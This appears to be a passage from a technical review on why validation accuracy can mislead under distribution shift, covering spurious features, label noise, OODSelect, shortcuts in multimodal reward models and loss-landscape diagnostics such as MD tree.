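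D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example of a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may contain information that the rest of the image lacks, so the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use them. Every well-trained model should then fail in the same way on unmarked skin, whereas models from an underspecified training procedure fail in different ways.

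This difference suggests a test, which is to train the same network several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed, and compare how much the results vary on validation data and on shifted data. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose accuracy on the ImageNet validation images was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. They ran tests of this kind in image classification, medical imaging, language processing and risk prediction from health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all four, though it was subtler in some.

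The test clearly applies to Camelyon17, a collection of tissue-slide images from five hospitals, each labelled as containing a tumour or not. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift on this dataset. Among models with a validation error of 5% on the training hospitals, error at a new hospital ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

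### A spurious feature in numbers

An invented example shows how one mechanism can make validation accuracy a good, useless or harmful guide. A model predicts a two-valued label from two features. The core feature matches the label 80% of the time in all the data. The spurious feature matches it 90% of the time in the training and validation data but only 40% in the shifted data. The two features' errors are independent given the label.

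When the features agree, every model follows them. When they disagree, a model follows the spurious feature in a share $w$ of cases and the core feature in the rest. In the validation data, both features are right in 72% of cases, only the core feature in 8% and only the spurious one in 18%. In the shifted data, these shares are 32%, 48% and 8%. In percentages, the two accuracies are therefore

$$\mathrm{acc}_P=72+8(1-w)+18w=80+10w,$$

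$$\mathrm{acc}_Q=32+48(1-w)+8w=80-40w.$$

| Share $w$ of disagreements decided by the spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% |

Each point gained in validation accuracy comes with a four-point loss in shifted accuracy. Better training makes this loss worse because the most accurate classifier on the training distribution always follows the spurious feature. Exactly one feature is right in 26% of validation cases, and the spurious feature is the right one in 18% of all validation cases.

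How much harm a spurious feature does depends on how reliable it remains after the shift. If it still matched the label 85% of the time, shifted accuracy would be $80+5w$, which rises with validation accuracy, so choosing by validation error would be correct. The ranking reverses only when the spurious feature becomes less reliable than the core feature. The example also covers underspecification. If both features matched the label 80% of the time in the training data, every model would have 80% validation accuracy regardless of $w$, but shifted accuracy would still range from 80% down to 40%.

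Validation data can show how reliable each feature is before the shift, but whether lower validation error goes with lower or higher test error depends on how reliable the spurious feature is after the shift. Even someone who knew exactly which features a model used would need information about the new setting to predict this.

### Inverse correlations in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove that performance on shifted data can fall as performance on the original distribution rises, even in linear regression. Their spurious features equal the target plus noise, and the amount of noise changes with the setting. In a minimal example, the target is $y=x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ is a reliable feature and $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. A model that uses only $x$ has a mean squared error of 1 in every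 setting. If the training data also include a spurious feature $z=y+\alpha\eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance 1 and $\alpha=1$, the best regression predicts $x+\tfrac12(z-x)$, which halves the training error to 0.5. On shifted data with $\alpha=3$, its error is $\tfrac14(1+\alpha^2)=2.5$. The spurious feature still correlates positively with the target there, but it is too noisy for the weight the regression gives it.

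Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in real data, using ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten further seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, accuracy on the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one moved in opposite directions as training went on. The differences in validation accuracy were small, and in some cases the pattern is visible only in enlarged plots.

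Training 24 last layers at once and penalising pairs that responded to the same features produced a wider range of models. Some had lower validation accuracy but higher accuracy at the new hospital. In places, the plots show accuracy at the new hospital rising and then falling as validation accuracy increases, so a practitioner who kept improving validation accuracy would eventually lose accuracy there.

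Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten epochs of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared and a vertical line remained. Researchers who keep only the models with the best validation accuracy have the same problem, because they discard the models that could reveal a trade-off.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets, this time without the penalty. On two of them, waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, validation accuracy was a poor guide both to when to stop training and to which training method to use. Waterbirds is weak evidence about ordinary data because its creators deliberately paired birds with misleading backgrounds. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are.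 The trade-off on Camelyon17 can also be avoided, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task exceed both the highest validation accuracy and the highest accuracy on shifted data in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

### Label noise and nuisance features

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study models that fit noisy labels exactly. If a digit 3 has the wrong label, its shape cannot explain that label, so the model has to fit it using nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. This may raise the error only slightly on validation data but much more when a shift changes those features.

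Sanyal and colleagues first experimented with coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and colour was a spurious feature. They trained networks of different widths until the networks made no errors on the training set. Validation accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions at higher rates of label noise.

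They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images sampled so that the region of the world partly revealed the label. With correct labels, the two accuracies were positively correlated despite this spurious feature. The correlation became negative when the label-noise probability was 0.5 and the networks fitted every label. With the same noise, it was positive but weaker when the networks did not fit every label, for example because training stopped early. Miller and colleagues had found one of their clearest linear relationships between the two accuracies on satellite images from the same source. Sanyal and colleagues reversed it only by combining a spurious feature, very heavy label noise and complete memorisation.

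Their theorem gives conditions under which a linear classifier must fail. The classifier has weights $\hat w$, and an input $x$ has the score $\hat w^\top x$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The shift adds a random vector $\delta$ that changes only nuisance features. Its components are independent, with means $\nu_i$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale $\sigma$. If the classifier gives weight to $k$ nuisance features, the conditions are:

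- each of these $k$ weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$
- on average, the shift pushes against the weights, so that $-\sum_i\hat w_i\nu_i\ge\gamma\sum_i|\hat w_i|$ over the nuisance features, for some $\gamma>0$
- the largest positive score, $C$, is at most $\tau\gamma k$

For any input with a positive score, the probability that the shift makes the score zero or negative is then at least

$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

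This happens because many small pushes in the same direction add up. The average push against the score is at least $\tau\gamma k$, which grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation around it grows only with $\sqrt k$. For $\tau=0.1$, $M=0.2$, $\gamma=0.25$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $C=1$, the bound guarantees that the chance of a changed prediction is at least 6% with 50 nuisance features, 68% with 100 and 98% with 200.

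Label noise matters because it increases $k$. A larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets always raised validation accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on the shifted data when some of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, more data therefore increased reliance on nuisance features while improving the validation score.

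The second condition is the most doubtful. In the simulations, Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift after training and pointed it against each classifier's weights. Their correlation was negative when the angle between the shift and the direction opposite to the weights was below 45 degrees, and it became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. In the Gaussian model by Miller and colleagues, the shift is almost perpendicular to the weights, and the usual line appears. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact perpendicularity is very unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough. But under their third condition, a small $\gamma$ is enough only if $\tau k$ is large compared with the scores. The theorem leaves open the empirical question of whether real shifts push against what models have memorised.

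### OODSelect and the effect of averaging

A shifted test set may contain a group of images on which the ranking of models reverses, even if accuracy on the whole set rises with validation accuracy, as it usually does. In the two-feature example, if the spurious feature stays 90% reliable on nine-tenths of the shifted data and falls to 40% on the rest, its overall reliability is 85%, so shifted accuracy still rises with validation accuracy. On the remaining tenth, however, accuracy falls four points for each one-point rise in validation accuracy across the same models.

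Salaudeen and colleagues, in their paper on aggregation, search for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly. For a chosen number $S$ of examples, they look for the subset on which the models' accuracies have the lowest correlation with their validation accuracies, both on the probit scale. There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

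$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P,\mathrm{acc}_Q^{\,s}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of example $j$ and the second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues report with a linear correlation of −0.3 or lower. The final column gives the rank correlation on the same subset.

| Shifted test data | Full set: examples | Full set: correlation | Subset: examples | Subset: correlation | Subset: rank correlation |
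|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
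| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal can be much stronger in smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.99 on 30,000 of the chest X-rays. The full-set figures for Camelyon17 are surprising because Miller and colleagues found no line there. Whether a line appears evidently depends on the pool of models as well as on the images.

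A search for examples with a negative correlation will tend to find some by chance, because among tens of thousands of images a few will happen to be easier for the worse models. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by dividing the models as well. They use 60% of the models to choose the examples and 20% to tune the method, then measure the correlation on the remaining 20%. A coincidence among the first group of models should not recur in the last. The reversal on chest X-rays was weaker but persisted when the models used to choose examples and the models used for testing came from different architecture families.

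In other controls, random subsets kept the positive correlation, so a smaller test set does not cause the reversal. The correlation was also often positive on images far from the training data, as measured by CLIP. It was usually close to zero on the most frequently misclassified images, which suggests that OODSelect does more than collect difficult cases. Hospital 5 is an exception, with a rank correlation of −0.74 on its 2,500 most misclassified images and 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

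Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with rank correlations. The table supports this for the X-rays and the comments, but not for hospital 5 or the sketches, where the rank correlation stayed positive. A few unusual models may have produced the negative linear correlation there. For someone choosing a model, the ranking matters more than the fit of a line.

Wrong labels in the test set are another possible cause. In a two-class task, a model that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong. On a group of such images, a model with 95% true accuracy would score 5% and a model with 80% would score 20%. This reversal would recur in new models, so dividing the models does not exclude it. The test on the most misclassified images does not exclude it either, because an image that every model gets wrong does not affect a correlation. But if each model's true accuracy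 were the same on all images, more than half of a subset would need wrong labels for its ranking to reverse. That is hard to believe of a subset of 55,000 out of 71,433 X-rays, though it is possible for small subsets.

The evidence that the subsets correspond to recognisable groups is weaker. On chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. However, 68% of images in the selected subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set, a modest difference. Automatically generated descriptions of the subsets in other datasets were inconsistent. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the conference proceedings only that it "can be".

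Despite this result, validation error can still be a good way to choose a model for the whole shifted test set. But it can mislead a user whose cases resemble the subset, such as a clinic that treats mainly one group of patients, even when the correlation on the full set is strong.

### Whether benchmarks with a line are misspecified

In their other 2025 paper, Salaudeen and colleagues call benchmarks misspecified if accuracy on shifted data rises in line with validation accuracy. Researchers designed many of these benchmarks to test whether models rely on spurious features, but they lack, Salaudeen and colleagues argue, the harmful shifts that would reveal it. Good results from ordinary training on them are therefore not evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice.

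Salaudeen states in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a suitable benchmark needs shifted data in which the correlation between the label and the non-causal features reverses, or its signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the two-feature example, the spurious feature's reliability would have to fall from 90% to below 80%. A fall to 85% is a real distribution shift, but a benchmark built on it would reward models for using the spurious feature.

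Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the familiar example of a model trained on photographs that mostly show cows in pasture and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. New photographs of cows in other pastures would not reveal this mistake, but photographs of cows on sand would. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for real cases of this kind in data from natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations.

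Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. A test set with a line, meaning a strong positive correlation between validation and test accuracy, is unsuitable for measuring reliance on spurious features, but it may still be useful for predicting accuracy under similar shifts. Discarding such test sets also risks circular reasoning, because researchers who kept only benchmarks without a line could not use that collection to estimate how often real shifts reverse the ranking of models.

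### Multimodal reward models

The same failure occurs in reward models, which score an AI assistant's answers. Developers use the scores to train the assistant or to choose among its answers. A multimodal reward model also takes an image as input, so it should give a higher score to the answer that describes the image correctly. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on each of three collections of human or automated preferences, then tested every model on all three.

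On held-out data from the collection it was trained on, a model picked the preferred of two answers 91.4% of the time on average. On the other collections, the average was 68.1%, and guessing would give 50%. The most extreme result came from training on a collection called POVID, which gave 100% accuracy on held-out POVID data but 47.8% on one of the other collections.

Li and colleagues then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on held-out data from the same collection fell by an average of only 1.2 points, so a model could do almost as well without the images. In POVID, the cause seems to be how its creators made the bad answers. They inserted false details into good answers, and these details were often irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether anything is true. Answer length explains only part of the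 problem, since the text-only models remained highly accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of good and bad answers.

To find out whether models given the images used the same shortcuts, Li and colleagues split each shifted test set by whether a text-only model answered correctly. The multimodal model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the cases the text-only model got wrong. Some of this gap may come from cases that are difficult for any model. A change to the training provides better evidence that shortcuts were partly responsible.

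In the changed procedure, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the multimodal one and multiplied the multimodal model's loss on each example by

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{multi}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{multi}}$ are the two models' losses on that example. An example that the text alone makes easy receives little weight, while one that defeats the text-only model receives more. This raised average accuracy on the other collections from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on held-out data from the same collection from 91.4% to 90.2%. A developer who compared the two training methods by validation accuracy alone would have kept the one that did 10.4 points worse on the other collections.

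## The view that diagnosis should read the loss landscape

A developer who has chosen the best available model may still want to improve it, but validation error gives little guidance on what to change. *Why do landscape diagnostics matter?*, an early abstract on this problem, considers a practitioner with a fixed budget who can collect more data, buy a larger model or tune the training settings more carefully. People who hold this view look for the answer in the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the model's parameters. If one network is too small and another was badly trained, they may have the same error rate but different landscapes around their solutions.

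The most direct test of this idea is MD tree, a small decision tree that Zhou and colleagues built to diagnose image classifiers.

### Failure sources and room for improvement

Zhou and colleagues write a trained network as $f_0=\mathcal A(p,n,t)$, the result of applying a training procedure $\mathcal A$ to a network with $p$ parameters, $n$ training examples and an optimiser setting $t$. In their experiments, $t$ is the batch size, the number of examples from which the optimiser computes each update. Smaller batches make the updates noisier. They consider four failure sources:

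- the batch size is too small
- the batch size is too large
- the network has too few parameters
- the training set has too few examples

A network can suffer from several of these at once, so Zhou and colleagues need a way to compare them. Their measure is room for improvement: the amount by which validation error would fall if a developer changed only the setting in question and found its best value. For model size, written $m_p$, it is

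$$\mathrm{RFI}(m_p,f_0)=\mathcal E_{\rm val}(f_0)-\min_{q\in[p,\,p_{\max}]}\mathcal E_{\rm val}\big(\mathcal A(q,n,t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal E_{\rm val}$ is validation error and $p_{\max}$ is the largest network the developer can afford. The other definitions have the same form. For a batch size that is too large ($m_t^{\uparrow}$), the search covers only smaller batches, and for one that is too small ($m_t^{\downarrow}$), only larger ones.

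MD tree has to determine whether the batch size is too large or too small, which depends on the sign of $\mathrm{RFI}(m_t^{\uparrow})-\mathrm{RFI}(m_t^{\downarrow})$. It also has to determine whether model size or batch size is the worse problem, which depends on the sign of $\mathrm{RFI}(m_p)-\max\{\mathrm{RFI}(m_t^{\uparrow}),\mathrm{RFI}(m_t^{\downarrow})\}$.

A hypothetical network has a validation error of 28%. Enlarging the network while keeping the same batch size lowers the error to 17% at best, an improvement of 11 points. Reducing the batch size instead lowers it to 24% at best, an improvement of 4 points, and increasing the batch size gives no improvement. The batch size is too large, but the developer should enlarge the network first because that can reduce the error more.

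Calculating these numbers requires training many alternative networks. MD tree is meant to predict their signs without that training, using measurements of the existing network.

### Sharpness, connectivity and similarity

The tree's features are training error, sharpness, mode connectivity and similarity of outputs, none of which requires validation data. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) had earlier used the last three together in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*.

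Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Zhou and colleagues measure it by the trace of the Hessian $\mathbf H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters. The full matrix is far too large to compute for a network with millions of parameters, but there is a way to estimate the trace without it. If $v$ is a vector whose entries are independently $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then $\mathbb E[v_iv_j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so

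$$\mathbb E[v^\top \mathbf H v]=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\mathbb E[v_iv_j]=\sum_i H_{ii}.$$

The product $\mathbf Hv$ costs about as much as computing one gradient, and Zhou and colleagues average over at most 100 random vectors.

Mode connectivity requires two networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds. Let their parameters be $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Zhou and colleagues join them by a Bezier curve,

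$$\gamma(s)=(1-s)^2\theta+2s(1-s)\varphi+s^2\theta',\qquad 0\le s\le 1,$$

and train the intermediate parameters $\varphi$ so that the training loss stays as low as possible along the curve. They then find the point $s^*$ at which the training error differs most from the average of the two ends. Their connectivity score is $-\mathcal E_{\rm tr}(\gamma(s^*))$, where $\mathcal E_{\rm tr}$ is training error in percent. A strongly negative score usually means that a barrier of high error separates the two solutions.

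Yang and colleagues define the score slightly differently, as the average error at the curve's two ends minus the error at $s^*$. The difference matters for poorly trained networks. If two networks each have a training error of 15% and the error stays at 15% along the whole curve, Yang and colleagues' score is 0, which means well connected, while the MD tree score is −15. The connectivity feature in MD tree therefore partly repeats the training error.

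Similarity describes whether the two networks treat the same examples alike. Let $F$ and $F'$ be their outputs on $m$ sampled examples, with one row per example. The matrices $K=FF^\top$ and $K'=F'F'^\top$ record how strongly each network's outputs for any two examples resemble each other. The measure, called centred kernel alignment, is

$$S=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KJK'J)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KJKJ)\,\operatorname{tr}(K'JK'J)}},\qquad J=I-\tfrac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

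where $J$ subtracts averages, as in an ordinary correlation. A value of 1 means that the two networks relate the examples to one another in the same way. Yang and colleagues compute it on blends of training images, because two networks that both fit the original images perfectly would agree on them trivially.

### Regimes of training

Yang and colleagues trained thousands of networks and organised them using two terms from statistical physics. "Temperature" is the amount of noise in training, which rises with smaller batches or a higher learning rate. "Load" is the quantity and quality of the data relative to model size. When they varied batch size and network width for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the measurements changed abruptly along certain boundaries and much less between them.

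They called the regions phases and numbered them. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, gave them descriptive names:

| Phase | Training loss | Sharpness | Connectivity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitted and undersized | High | High | Negative | Not used |
| Underfitted | High | High | Positive | Not used |
| Undersized | Low | Low | Negative | Not used |
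| Overfitted | Low | Low | Near zero | Low |
| Generalising | Low | Low | Near zero | High |

In Yang and colleagues' version of the score, positive connectivity means that the curve passes through better solutions than those at either end, so training stopped short of a good optimum. Test accuracy was highest in the generalising phase.

Yang and colleagues found several cases in which sharpness alone does not predict how well a network does on new data, as many researchers had hoped it would. Undersized networks were about as flat as some of the well-connected ones but less accurate. Raising the share of random training labels hardly changed sharpness, although it made connectivity much worse. More training data improved test accuracy but made the solutions sharper and less well connected, and only similarity increased along with accuracy.

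Sharpness could even be misleading when 10% of the labels were random and the learning rate stayed constant. Among narrow networks, flat solutions with almost no training loss did worse on test data than sharp solutions with high training loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that too little noise during training kept the optimiser from exploring enough of the landscape.

*A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses these regimes to give practical advice on pruning, the removal of parameters from a trained network. The researchers pruned thousands of networks to between 5% and 80% of their parameters, then retrained two copies of each and compared them. If the copies were poorly connected, noisier training before pruning improved the final result. If they were well connected but their outputs differed, less noise was better. The same change in batch size can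 therefore help or harm a network depending on its connectivity, which is why MD tree splits on connectivity before sharpness.

### How the tree reaches a diagnosis

At each step, an ordinary decision tree chooses the feature and threshold that best separate the training examples. With few examples, it can easily pick a feature that separates them only by chance. MD tree fixes the order of features in advance, with training error first, then connectivity, and finally sharpness or similarity, so only the thresholds depend on the examples.

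Zhou and colleagues fit the thresholds one at a time, from the top of the tree to the bottom. For each threshold, they choose a starting value and a range, such as −10 and the interval from −30 to 0 for connectivity. They then use the bounded Brent method to search that range for the threshold that gives the most correct diagnoses on the training examples. This method works best on smooth functions, but the number of correct diagnoses changes in jumps as the threshold passes individual networks. The hand-chosen ranges may therefore affect the result, especially when there are few examples.

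The two questions use different parts of the tree. For batch size, a typical path leads from poor connectivity and high sharpness to the diagnosis that the batches are too large. This agrees with the earlier finding that large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima. Replacing sharpness with similarity in the deepest split made little difference to accuracy.

### Results on networks trained with wrong labels

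Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 13 widths, 13 batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and ten amounts of data from 10% to 100% of the training set. They trained each of the 1,690 configurations with five random seeds. A second pool has the same configurations, but 10% of the training labels are wrong. They fitted the tree's thresholds on configurations from the clean pool, then used the tree to diagnose those in the noisy one. For the batch-size question, they left out the 130 configurations that already had the best batch size, leaving 1,560 to diagnose.

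With 96 training configurations, MD tree was correct on the batch-size question in 87.7% of cases. An ordinary decision tree that used training and validation error and loss scored 14.88 points lower. A stronger baseline that also used the network's size and the amount of training data came closer but still did worse than MD tree. On the question of model size or batch size, which has two possible answers, MD tree reached 74.11% with 160 training configurations. The validation tree scored 18.31 points lower, at about 56%.

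MD tree can distinguish the two underfitting networks described earlier, which the conventional rule could not. It attributes the problem to model size in the network that was too small, which is poorly connected, and to batch size in the other, which is well connected. The calculated room for improvement confirms both diagnoses. MD tree also separates two overfitting networks. One is in a sharp minimum and needs a different batch size, while the other has low similarity and needs more data. These pairs show that the measurements can contain information missing from the error rates, but the tree still gives the wrong answer to the model-size question in about a quarter of cases.

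MD tree also differs from the validation tree in both its features and its fixed order, which experts chose in advance. When Zhou and colleagues gave an ordinary tree the same landscape features and 12 training configurations, it did 12.71 points worse than MD tree, so much of the advantage in very small samples comes from the fixed order. No baseline tree uses validation features in an order chosen by experts, so the results don't isolate the value of the landscape measurements.

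That order comes largely from Yang and colleagues, who also supplied most of the networks in the pools and had already examined networks trained with 10% wrong labels. The thresholds were set without the noisy pool, but what Yang and colleagues learned from similar networks may have influenced the tree's structure. The evidence would be stronger if the structure had been fixed first and then tested on networks that played no part in its design, as in Zaveri's test of a selection rule.

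### What a correct diagnosis is worth

Diagnostic accuracy counts every mistake equally, although a wrong answer does little harm when two failure sources are almost equally severe. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured how much test accuracy improves when a developer follows the diagnosis and makes one change. The table gives average gains in percentage points. "One step" means moving a single step in the recommended direction, and "best step" means using the best value in that direction.

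| Diagnosis | Batch size only: one step | Batch size only: best step | Batch or model size: one step | Batch or model size: best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 3.50 | 1.19 | 5.03 |
| Tree on known training settings | 0.92 | 3.52 | 1.48 | 6.59 |
| Tree on validation features | 1.24 | 4.63 | 1.42 | 6.33 |
| MD tree | 1.34 | 5.52 | 1.73 | 8.10 |
| Always correct | 1.48 | 5.83 | 1.92 | 8.83 |

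With the best step in batch size, MD tree achieves 87% of the possible gain over a random diagnosis, and the validation tree achieves 48%. But finding the best step requires a search, and Zhou and colleagues leave predicting it to future work. With a single step, the two trees differ by only 0.10 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. When model size is also an option, the single-step difference is clearer, at 0.31 points.

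These averages include many deliberately poor configurations, such as very narrow networks trained on a tenth of the data. A developer whose network is reasonably well tuned should expect less.

### What the measurements require

Measuring sharpness and connectivity adds little computing time for a team that has already trained several copies of its network. For ResNet-18 with a batch size of 128, training five copies took 17,492 seconds. Measuring sharpness took another 43 seconds (0.24% of the training time), and measuring connectivity took 1,233 seconds (7.04%).

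Diagnosis takes much longer for a developer who has only one network. Connectivity and similarity both require a second copy, which takes about 3,500 seconds to train. Finding and checking the curve would then take another 35% of that time. The tree's training set also requires more networks than its 96 examples suggest, because each example is a configuration with five networks.

The need for a second copy trained with the same settings conflicts with the method's purpose. Zhou and colleagues want to diagnose, without retraining, networks whose training settings are unknown and whose data may be proprietary. Nobody can train that copy without knowing the settings. Even sharpness and training error, which need only one network, require training data. MD tree as tested therefore suits a laboratory examining its own networks better than someone who has downloaded a single trained model.

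### The role of validation error in the definition

The claim that validation error cannot identify causes is true only of a single network's validation error. Zhou and colleagues define the failure source by the validation errors of several networks that differ in one setting, so comparing those errors does identify it. For example, a developer can find out whether a batch size of 256 is too large by training the network with the other 12 batch sizes and comparing the results. MD tree can predict the outcome with less computation, once someone has trained and labelled enough networks to fit its thresholds.

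The diagnosis also depends on the limits of the search. In the invented example, model size was the worse problem because a larger network could reduce the error from 28% to 17%. If the developer could train only a slightly larger network, with an error of 25%, changing the model size would reduce the error by 3 points, while changing the batch size could reduce it by 4. The correct diagnosis would then be batch size, although the network and its loss landscape had not changed. Unless someone refits it, MD tree has no information about the new limit and would give the same diagnosis as before.

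Room for improvement is also measured by changing one setting at a time. A larger network may need a different batch size to do well, so the best single change may not be the first step towards the best combination. The list of failure sources is short, and "clean the labels" is not a possible diagnosis even though wrong labels affect every network in the noisy pool.

The change to a network that most reduces validation error on the original data may not be the one that most reduces error on the shifted data, so the network can have a different correct diagnosis for each. Zhou and colleagues also tested MD tree on corrupted images, long-tailed training data and Vision Transformers, but the main results above are for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

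### Sharpness can change while the function stays the same

A more basic objection is that sharpness depends on how a network happens to represent its function. Consider a model with two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, that multiplies its input by $ab$. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, the loss is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2,$$

and the trace of its Hessian is $a^2+b^2$. At $a=b=1$ the trace is 2, but at $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ it is 100.01. The two models give the same output for every input and therefore have the same error on any test data, although one is 50 times as sharp as the other.

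The same rescaling works in many neural networks. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts a 2017 result that such changes can make sharpness arbitrarily large without affecting the learned function. Researchers have since developed measures that rescaling does not change, and some of these again link flatness to good performance on new data. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) builds a theory on such a measure, because earlier correlations leave it unclear whether raw flatness or flatness corrected for rescaling is what matters.

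MD tree uses the raw trace. The objection is less serious within the ResNet pools, because one training procedure produced all the networks and nobody rescaled them deliberately. It matters more for a threshold applied to networks from elsewhere, whose parameters may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### Successors and related tests

The closest thing to a replication of MD tree is a collection of about 2,500 networks by Schürholt and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote MD tree. Ten of its 12 groups are image classifiers, one consists of GPT-2 language models, and one consists of physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. They report that every group covers all the phases, which supports the claim that the phases are not peculiar to ResNets on CIFAR-10. But they apply the phases to transfer learning and to averaging networks' parameters,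 so their results don't show how often MD tree would diagnose these models correctly.

The usual interpretation of sharpness can also fail for physics-informed networks. *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which again shares authors with the earlier studies, examined five types of scientific model. On a convection equation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose steeply just as the training loss fell fastest. The paper calls this "deceptive sharpness" because the sharp solution was a good one. It also describes "deceptive flatness", in which the curvature was small but the loss remained high because the gradients gave the optimiser almost no direction.

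Both patterns contradict the table of phases, where high loss goes with high sharpness. MD tree would avoid part of the problem by splitting on training error first, which separates a flat plateau with high loss from a flat solution with low loss. A sharpness threshold learned from ResNets would still be of little use for physics-informed networks, where the largest eigenvalue exceeded 1,000, and sometimes 10,000, compared with around 10 for ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues drew the boundaries of their own three regimes from training loss and test error, much as the conventional rule does.

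Researchers also have not settled on which measurements to use. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a software package with a new measure of the landscape's smoothness, based on the distances between its saddle points and minima. This measure detected changes during training that conventional measures missed.

Attempts to diagnose a wider range of faults have been much less successful than MD tree. *Deep4ge* (2026) assigned faulty training runs to one of seven categories, using measurements from every epoch. Its best classifier had an average F1 score of 0.381. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed faults and false alarms. Using only the final epoch lowered the score only slightly, to 0.355, while guessing categories in proportion to their frequency gave 0.141.

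In an independent study, *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) tested whether curvature improves such diagnoses. Jahan inserted faults into 38 real programs and recorded 5,542 training runs, measuring curvature with Hessian-vector products rather than the trace, and did not use connectivity. Curvature helped detect runs whose loss explodes. After one epoch, it raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.918 to 0.977 on programs excluded from the classifier's training.

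Adding curvature raised the same score only from 0.730 to 0.731 for detecting a gap of at least 10 points between training and validation accuracy. This is weak evidence against landscape measurements, because the basic features already included the two accuracies Jahan used to compute the gap.

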